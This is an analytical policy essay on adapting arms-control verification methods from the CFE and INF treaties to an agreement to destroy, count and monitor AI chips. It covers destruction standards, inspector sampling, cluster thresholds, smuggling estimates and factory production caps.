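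The CFE Treaty accepted tanks without engines for destruction, but an agreement meant to reduce computing power would need to accept only working chips. Chip factories produce many rejects, and a packaged reject can look exactly like a working chip, even under X-rays. Inspectors would therefore have to switch on some of the chips before they are destroyed.

### Breaking the right parts

A chip is much easier to ruin permanently than a tank. A welder can close a cut in a hull, but nobody can realistically rejoin the microscopic circuits in a cracked processor. The crew only has to make sure it breaks the silicon itself, because if it saws through the circuit board but misses the chip package, a repair shop could move the package to a new board.

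Requiring crews to damage specified parts therefore works well for chips. A crew could punch or drill through every processor and memory stack, much as CFE crews damaged a tank's breech and drive openings. This would leave most of the package intact, so an inspector could still recognise the model and perhaps read the chip's number.

The INF rule that cuts must miss assembly joints would not work for AI chips. Thousands of tiny connections join the parts of a package, and no inspector could measure whether a cut had missed them. But the reason for the rule, to keep parts from being reused, still applies. A crew could heat a package until its memory stacks came loose, without necessarily damaging them. Reusing the stacks would be difficult, but only three companies make this kind of memory, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, so a state that was short of it might try.

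### Fragment size

Official standards for destroying data storage solve this problem by limiting the size of the pieces. The US National Security Agency's rules for solid-state storage require particles with edges of no more than 2 millimetres. The German standard DIN 66399 has seven levels for electronic storage such as memory sticks, and the five strictest set a maximum area for each fragment.

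The table applies those limits to an H100. Its processor measures about 814 square millimetres, and each memory stack is roughly 11 millimetres square.

| DIN 66399 level | Largest fragment | Minimum pieces from the processor | Could a memory stack survive whole? |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-3 | 160 mm² | 6 | Yes |
| E-4 | 30 mm² | 28 | No |
| E-5 | 10 mm² | 82 | No |
| E-6 | 1 mm² | 814 | No |
| E-7 | 0.5 mm² | 1,628 | No |

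These standards are meant to stop anyone from reading data off the fragments. A crew that only needed to stop a chip from computing could leave larger pieces, as long as the size limit was smaller than any part worth saving. With a limit of 160 square millimetres, a shredder could destroy the processor but leave a memory stack undamaged. Shredding to 30 square millimetres would break both, and would be cheaper than meeting the American 2-millimetre rule.

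Inspectors could use a sieve to check the size of the pieces left after the chips are destroyed, and compare the weight of the debris with the weight of the original chips. The owner could choose the machine that destroys the chips, as states could under the CFE Treaty.

### What the owner could keep

CFE states were allowed to salvage tank engines, and many did. The equivalent for an AI chip would be salvaging its memory, which an agreement should not allow. Article V(7) goes further and bans salvaging any component without permission, which is sensible for the chip package but could be wasteful for the rest of a server. The annex could list parts that owners may keep, such as power supplies, cooling equipment and ordinary processors, and could let refiners recover metal from the fragments.

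Even a short list would have some cost. A state that kept its racks, power supplies and cooling could install new chips sooner.

### Serial numbers, the watch and the certificate

CFE inspectors relied on matching serial numbers, which can't be done once a chip is shredded. Inspectors could instead watch the shredding continuously, as the CFE states agreed for Germany's cutting machine.

Destroying the chips in two steps would preserve some of the treaties' method. A crew could first punch a hole in each package, leaving its serial number readable, and shred it days later. A second team could check the numbers on the punched packages before shredding. The chips would need extra handling, but inspectors would not have to stay for the whole job.

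The number printed on a package is weak evidence, because an owner could move the lid to another chip or engrave a false number. An electronic identifier inside the chip would be harder to fake. *ohgood a coordination body for compute governance*, a forum post, recommends identifiers that software can query, but says it is hard to protect them perfectly against forgery when people have unlimited physical access to the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain that anyone who extracted a chip's private key could fake the chip's location. Someone with the key might also be able to make a dummy identify itself as the real chip.

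A shared register would make it riskier to fake a chip's destruction. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a register that would track each advanced chip from the factory to its destruction, much as inspectors account for nuclear material. If a chip's serial number turned up in a working server after the chip was reported shredded, other states would have good evidence of cheating. The MIRI draft requires a similar register of monitored chips, with serial numbers where available and updates at least every 90 days.

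Continuous observation would matter more for chips than it did for missiles, because a chip package fits in a coat pocket and would be much easier to swap unnoticed than a rocket stage. Each chip would have to be watched continuously from the moment inspectors tested or identified it until its fragments came out of the destruction machine. Cameras and sealed crates could cover most of that time.

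The chips would be most vulnerable during transport. The MIRI draft requires states to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and allows inspectors to observe the move. It also lets the Technical Body demand records of who held the chips along the way.

The joint certificate needs the least change. Article V(7) requires a certificate but does not name the signatories. Requiring inspectors to sign it would give them the influence INF inspectors had. A certificate for chips could cover a whole batch and list each serial number, the test results and the weight of the debris.

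### A million chips a year

To destroy a million chips in a year, crews would have to process about 2,740 a day if they worked every day, or 4,000 a day if they worked 250 days. Even the lower rate would be about 70 times the CFE states' combined average of about 39 weapons a day.

A million chips is only about 5 per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide, using estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation. Destroying half of the worldwide stock in a year would mean destroying about 27,700 chips a day.

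The shredding itself should be manageable. If each chip arrived on a board weighing about a kilogram, a day's load would weigh less than three tonnes, which is modest for an industrial shredder. The work could also be split among ten sites, each shredding about 274 chips a day, or the contents of 34 eight-chip servers.

Identification would take more labour. At ten seconds per chip, one person would need about seven and a half hours to scan a day's serial numbers. Removing chips from 343 servers a day would take longer. Properly testing whether every chip works would take longer still, which is the main reason to test only a sample.

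### Finding dummies and dead chips

Suppose a state hands over a million chips and some of them are false, either empty packages or factory rejects. If a share *p* of the chips is false and inspectors test *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false chip is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If 1 per cent are false, 300 tests give about a 95 per cent chance. If only 0.1 per cent are false, 300 tests give about a 26 per cent chance, and inspectors need about 3,000 to reach 95 per cent.

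The table shows what a state could gain by cheating at each rate. The values are based on Scher and colleagues' figure of about $500,000 for 16 H100s in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each. Older chips would be worth less.

| Share false | Real chips kept back | Approximate value | Tests for a 95% chance | Average tests a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | $1.6 billion | 59 | under 1 |
| 1% | 10,000 | $310 million | about 300 | about 1 |
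| 0.1% | 1,000 | $31 million | about 3,000 | about 8 |
| 0.01% | 100 | $3 million | about 30,000 | about 82 |

About 3,000 tests a year seems a reasonable minimum. That is only about eight a day, and a thousand chips kept back would be more than sixty times the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold of 16 H100s.

These figures assume that every chip has the same chance of selection, that the owner does not know which chips inspectors will choose until it has handed over the batch, that it cannot swap a chip after the draw, and that the test identifies every false chip. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes similar random sampling to check how data centres use their chips, with samples drawn from records that the owner has already committed to.

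The sample in the table covers the whole year, so inspectors might not find a false chip until months after the cheating began. If 1 per cent of each day's chips were false, inspectors would need to test about 285 of that day's 2,740 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. A compromise that requires fewer tests would be to hold chips in sealed storage and sample a month's worth at a time.

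Some genuine chips fail from age or rough handling, so a dead chip in the sample would not prove fraud. If 1 per cent of an honest state's chips had failed, a sample of 300 would contain three dead chips on average, and eight or more only about once in a hundred samples. The agreement would have to set in advance how many failures should trigger a test of the whole batch.

It would also need to settle whether destroying dead chips earns any credit. Article V(7) counts dead chips as working until they are destroyed, so a state could lower its count by shredding chips that were already useless. That does no harm if the aim is to account for every chip. But if two states had each promised to destroy a million working chips, one could fill part of its quota with dead chips and lose less computing power than the other. States could avoid this by declaring dead chips separately and not counting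 them towards the quota.

### How to test a chip

A test has to show that a chip can do the work expected of that chip model. Inspectors could have the chip run a large calculation on random inputs, fill its memory, and measure the time and power used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the H100 already has counters that record its operations and memory use. An owner might alter the software that reports these counts, but the time taken to reach a correct answer is harder to fake.

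The machine running the test should have no outside connection, or it could send the problem to a good chip elsewhere. An owner might also hide a good chip inside the machine. Inspectors could guard against this by asking for several identical machines and choosing one to take apart, much as INF inspectors chose canisters to open at Votkinsk.

### Access and secrecy

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, lists the trade-off between transparency and security among the main challenges of checking compliance with an AI agreement.

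Destroying a chip exposes much less sensitive information than monitoring one in use. Baker and colleagues mainly want to protect AI models, data and code, and a chip awaiting destruction need not hold any of these. Its fast memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off. A server's drives keep their data, so the owner should remove them before inspectors arrive. Small amounts of software and some cryptographic keys may remain on the board, which the owner could wipe after the test or shred with the chip.

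Article IV of the MIRI draft bars inspectors from taking storage devices or data out of a training facility. Article V(7) has no matching rule for destruction. The annex could add one and also bar inspectors from taking away an intact chip or a large fragment.

Chip designs need more protection than data. A laboratory with an intact package could strip the processor layer by layer and photograph its circuits. This would reveal little about a chip on open sale, since a rival could already buy one. It would matter more for chips that a company makes only for its own data centres, or that the United States tries to keep out of China. Inspectors can time a chip's calculations without looking inside it, so they would not need the close access that checking a warhead requires.

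The two sides would still have to agree on whose equipment to use. *If you can't trust then verify*, a forum post, says that the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design that both could trust, because each feared that the other's spies would tamper with it. To test chips before destroying them, the owner could supply the test machine, and the inspectors could supply the test problems and check the answers on their own computers. The inspectors would gain little by tampering with a tested chip, because it would be destroyed soon afterward.

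The choice of site also affects secrecy. Testing chips in the data centre would be convenient because they are already installed there, but inspectors would see the building's layout and equipment. Using a separate destruction site, like the INF elimination facilities, would keep inspectors out of the data centre, but the owner could swap chips during transport.

Some trust would still be necessary in either case. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that states must still trust each other's declarations, the monitoring equipment and the inspectors, and must trust the other side not to use inspections for spying. He is criticizing a plan to monitor nearly all the world's AI computing, and his argument is weaker for a site where inspectors see only chips that are about to be shredded. But the two sides would do well to agree on how to run the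 tests before the first chips arrive, to avoid another dispute like the one over X-rays at Votkinsk.

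## Could the treaties' counting rules be used for AI chips?

A CFE inspector could usually tell whether a vehicle counted as a tank from its weight and its gun. Proposed limits on AI chips depend on how many calculations a chip can do per second, which nobody can see from the outside. These limits also tend to apply to groups of chips, whereas the CFE definitions applied to individual vehicles.

### What the threshold measures

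The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues uses Nvidia's H100 as its unit of computing power. One "H100-equivalent" is 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The draft also gives this as a Total Processing Performance score of 15,840, which is the speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits (990 × 16). The score allows comparisons between chips that work with numbers of different lengths.

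States would have to declare and monitor every "covered chip cluster", meaning a set of chips with a combined capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on a job. A building with only two eight-chip H100 servers is exactly at the limit of 16, and adding a third would create a covered cluster.

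Older chips count for less. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) treats 60 of Nvidia's A100s, the generation before the H100, as equal to 19 H100s. An owner could therefore keep about 50 A100s, equal to about 16 H100s, without having to declare them.

Inspectors would need an agreed list of chip models, like the CFE's list of existing types, with a score for each model. Scher and colleagues think current AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips by their large, fast memory and circuits for multiplying matrices.

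### Splitting a cluster

Suppose a company has 160 H100s in one building, forming one cluster ten times the threshold. If the company moves them to ten distant buildings, with 16 in each and only slow links between them, it no longer has any covered clusters. The number of chips it must declare falls from 160 to zero, although it hasn't destroyed or altered any. Even the CFE's easiest reclassification, of the MT-LB, required some change to each vehicle.

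The draft forbids states from splitting up or hiding chips to avoid the threshold, or rotating them among sites to defeat monitoring. But these rules depend on the owner's purpose, and a company could have an innocent reason for running ten small sites. The draft's definition of a cluster helps more, because it includes ten sites that work on one job, however slow their links are. Inspectors would still have to find out that the sites were working together, and nobody would be monitoring them.

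Scher and colleagues chose 16 because a model trains slowly on so few chips. They estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to do 10²² operations, the threshold above which a training run needs approval, and two years to do 10²⁴, above which the draft bans it. All 160 chips together would need about 73 days to reach 10²⁴, if the slow links did not hold them back. The draft would also restrict research on ways to train models across unmonitored sites.

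A fixed threshold would soon be too high, because the computing needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. To give the same protection, a threshold of 16 would have to fall to about five after one year and below two after two years. The tank definition never had this problem, because the danger posed by a 75-millimetre gun did not grow at that rate.

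Lowering the threshold would make hidden clusters harder to find. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to locate, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. The draft gives states 120 days to declare all covered clusters, but according to its appendix, the 16-chip clusters are not expected to be registered until the second year.

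### A chip just below the limit

A limit on individual chips would encourage companies to design chips that fall just below it. If only chips scoring 15,840 or more counted, a company could avoid the limit by building chips that scored 15,000. About 1,056 of these would do the work of 1,000 H100s.

Nvidia has already designed a chip for China, the H20, to stay within the limits of American export controls. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before the United States tightened the rules in April 2025, according to Epoch AI.

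The MIRI draft mostly avoids this problem by adding up the capacity of all the chips in a cluster. The 1,056 weaker chips would count as 1,000 H100s, so the designer would gain nothing.

But a chip can also improve in ways that operations per second don't measure, such as faster memory or better links to other chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold. A ceiling on operations would have missed much of that growth. The CFE ceilings had a similar weakness because they ignored quality.

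### Chips that nobody declared

The deeper the cuts, the more an undeclared stock matters. Suppose a state declares 100 chips and hides five more:

| Declared chips destroyed | Chips meant to remain | Chips that actually remain | Excess over the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75 | 80 | 7% |
| 40 | 60 | 65 | 8% |
| 90 | 10 | 15 | 50% |
| 99 | 1 | 6 | 500% |

The second row is close to the cut the CFE Treaty required in the Warsaw Pact's tanks. With a cut of that size, five hidden weapons for every hundred declared before the cut would have been a minor problem. After a 90 per cent cut in chips, the same proportion hidden would leave the state with 50 per cent more chips than it was allowed.

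This calculation is an objection to a simple deal in which the United States and China would each destroy a fraction of their chips. Some supporters of such a deal expect intelligence agencies to estimate the other side's stock to within 5 per cent. That would probably be accurate enough for a modest cut, but not for a very deep one.

Equal ceilings would also make hidden chips matter more on the side that started with the larger stock. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Suppose each country could keep 5 per cent of the world total. The United States would have to destroy 93 per cent of its stock and China half. If each had also hidden chips equal to 5 per cent of the stock it declared before the cuts, the United States would end up 72 per cent over its ceiling and China only 10 per cent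 over. China would therefore have good reason to demand very thorough inspections.

### How well does anyone know the stock?

By January 2026, companies had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Such totals rest on rough estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% confidence intervals, and the top of most intervals is about twice the bottom. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia, which publishes more information, and least confident about Amazon's Trainium chips. Governments could get more accurate figures by demanding the companies' sales records.

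Sales figures show how many chips exist but not where they are. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) collected public data on more than 500 large systems and estimated that these held only 10 to 20 per cent of the capacity of all such systems.

Smuggled chips are the most likely to go undeclared. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It added up the diversions alleged in indictments and news reports, adjusting for undetected cases, and separately multiplied the likely number of Chinese dealers by the likely sales of each. The two results overlap, but both depend heavily on guesses about undetected smuggling.

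In one alleged case, the Singaporean company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. A shared register of chips should reveal this kind of discrepancy, though the discrepancy does not prove that the missing 50,000 went to China.

The smuggled chips are a large share of China's total. By Epoch AI's figures, China had bought legally or made at home the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s. Suppose it declared only these and cut them to a target of one tenth, or 120,000. If it also hid the equivalent of 660,000 smuggled H100s, it would have 780,000 left, six and a half times the target. With the low estimate of 290,000 smuggled, it would have more than three times the target.

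This is a worst case. Selling these chips is not illegal in China, so the authorities could probably find and declare many of them if they wanted to. American negotiators would also know enough about the smuggling to reject a declaration that left out the smuggled chips.

### Watching the chip factories

Factory monitoring is the most promising treaty method to apply to AI chips. The INF system's weak point was secret assembly outside the monitored factories, which would be harder with AI chips because their production is unusually concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and Scher and colleagues think that only two or three of its plants support the process used for most AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines those plants need.

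Inspectors at a chip plant would have a harder job than those at Votkinsk, who could look for a missile of known length. A plant that makes AI chips may also make phone chips, and inspectors can tell little about the processors in a box from the outside. The draft would therefore require inspectors to track AI chips until they are installed, and would halt production wherever tracking was not possible.

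Politics could also be an obstacle, because Taiwan would probably not be a party to the agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which international inspectors already visit Taiwan's nuclear facilities. China's own chip production would need separate monitoring and is growing in importance. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least by the chips' rated speed.

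### How fast could factories replace destroyed chips?

If the factories kept running, they could replace the destroyed chips within months. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips, with as much computing capacity as 2 million H100s. At that rate, this one product line could replace a million destroyed H100s in less than seven weeks.

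The table shows roughly how long the whole world would take to get back to the stock it had before the destruction. The estimates assume that every chip sold so far still works and that past growth was steady.

| Share of stock destroyed | If production keeps growing | If production stays flat |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 months | 3 months |
| 50% | 5 months | 7 months |
| 90% | 8 months | 12 months |
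| 100% | 9 months | 13 months |

Destroying every AI chip in the world would set computing capacity back by about a year if nobody limited production. The INF Treaty avoided this problem by banning new missiles.

The MIRI draft would let the United States and China jointly cap annual production at roughly the number of chips needed to replace ageing ones and allow modest growth. Epoch AI estimates that a chip typically lasts three to six years, so replacement alone would require new chips equal to between a sixth and a third of the permitted stock each year.

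A cap would still leave factories able to produce much more if a state broke the agreement. Scher and colleagues say that if states also dismantled the supply chain, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild the parts it needed. They don't recommend this, because they think monitoring can work and would preserve the benefits of existing AI. But a state that doubted the monitoring would have a strong case for closing factories as well as destroying chips.

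### Chips moved abroad

Before signing an AI agreement, a state could send chips to a country that hasn't joined it, as the Soviet Union moved weapons beyond the Urals. The chips would be more useful there than the tanks were, because a company can use a distant data centre over the internet the same day. Epoch AI notes that Chinese customers already rent chips abroad, which American export rules generally allow.

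The draft would require states to get approval before moving chips, and they would normally not get it for transfers to non-members. These rules would start only when the agreement took effect, so owners could move chips during the negotiations. Negotiators could reduce the incentive to do this by choosing an earlier date for the count and by counting chips that a state's companies own or control abroad. Companies could respond by renting from foreign owners, so the countries with large data centres would need to join too.

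### Older chips passed to others

The nearest current parallel to NATO's cascading is Nvidia's sale of H200 chips, which are older than its Blackwell chips, to China. In December 2025, President Trump decided to allow the sales, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). A January 2026 rule limited them to half the number sold in the United States, which Epoch AI interprets as up to about a million chips.

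The resemblance is weak because China did not have to scrap anything in return and the chips were not surplus. IFP reports that Nvidia made about 250,000 new H200s for Chinese orders by early March 2026, then paused production while it waited for Beijing to approve the imports.

An agreement could still allow real cascading and handle it better than the CFE Treaty did. If a ceiling counted chips, an ally that swapped 100 A100s for 100 H100s would roughly triple its computing power without exceeding its limit. If the ceiling counted H100-equivalents, the ally would have to scrap about 316 A100s to make room for the 100 H100s. The CFE Treaty had no such exchange rate, so Greece and Turkey could replace old tanks with better ones one for one.

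### Chips kept for permitted uses

Owners would have more reason to convert AI chips than states had to convert tanks. A tank without a turret has few uses, but most AI computing probably goes to purposes other than developing and running the most advanced models, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, so destroying all AI chips would be a real economic loss.

The draft would let owners keep running existing models but not train large new ones. One way to enforce this is to connect the chips with slow cables, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster links between chips than running a finished model does. An agreement could also limit a chip's speed or require it to stay switched off.

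These measures are much easier to reverse than the cuts on a converted tank. A technician can replace a cable in minutes, but restoring the tank would mean rebuilding its hull in a workshop. CFE inspectors could therefore check a conversion and leave, whereas chips would need continuous monitoring and should still be counted.

The distinction between training models and running them may also become less useful. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to greatly speed up the creation of superintelligence through their work alone. Models have improved considerably since then, and a model that can do AI research is dangerous to run at large scale even if nobody trains a new one.

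### How far does the arms-control analogy go?

Researchers who find the treaties encouraging point out that inspectors have solved many similar problems. In a June 2026 Uppsala University blog post, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In two-party treaties, the states inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Treaties with more members used an international body's inspectors 47 per cent of the time, and those inspectors relied far more on cameras, seals and other remote monitoring.

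They conclude from this that a multilateral AI treaty needs its own inspectorate, with continuous monitoring of power use, chip exports and cloud services, and visits when something looks wrong. They also want unusual computing activity to trigger inspections automatically, because governments have been reluctant to accuse states with powerful allies.

The data support an inspectorate less firmly than the paper suggests, since 47 per cent is under half. The CFE Treaty had 22 members at signature and operated without one. In the paper's data, every clause protecting satellites and other national technical means came from a two-party treaty. The data seem to omit the CFE Treaty here, because its Article XV forbids members to interfere with each other's technical means or to hide things from them. A multilateral AI treaty with such a clause would therefore be less novel than the paper suggests.

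Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy has weaknesses. Sarin has no civilian use, but the same AI chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so inspection rules would need constant revision. Good inspectors would also be hard to keep, because a nuclear or chemical weapons inspector earns $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior AI engineer may earn $500,000 or more.

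Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, is more worried about secrets. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that a monitor checking whether a training run is within its limit may also learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do military work. Better analysis makes this worse because it extracts more from the same data. The inspected state then restricts access, the other side becomes less certain and asks for more, and the two can end up further from agreement.

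Daley also thinks evidence alone cannot settle how much checking is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. The two governments failed to agree on a complete ban, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Opponents of a chip agreement could likewise treat every possible hidden cluster as proof that the agreement is unverifiable.

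His warning applies mainly to monitoring chips in use, because he has in mind an agreement to declare large training runs. Inspectors learn much less from a chip that is about to be shredded. But an agreement to destroy chips would not remove the problem, because each side would still have to show how many it had left and where they were. A full inventory would tell a rival a good deal about a country's computing power, and the deeper the cuts, the more complete the inventory would need to be.

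Daley considers training computation defensible to monitor in the near term, because a large run needs visible amounts of power and hardware, but he expects it to become less useful as models gain abilities without new training. The Uppsala researchers would probably agree, so the two sides seem to differ mainly about which difficulty will be hardest. For a chip count, the most serious difficulty seems to be the speed of change, since negotiators could agree on how to protect secrets and still find within two years that their threshold was too high.
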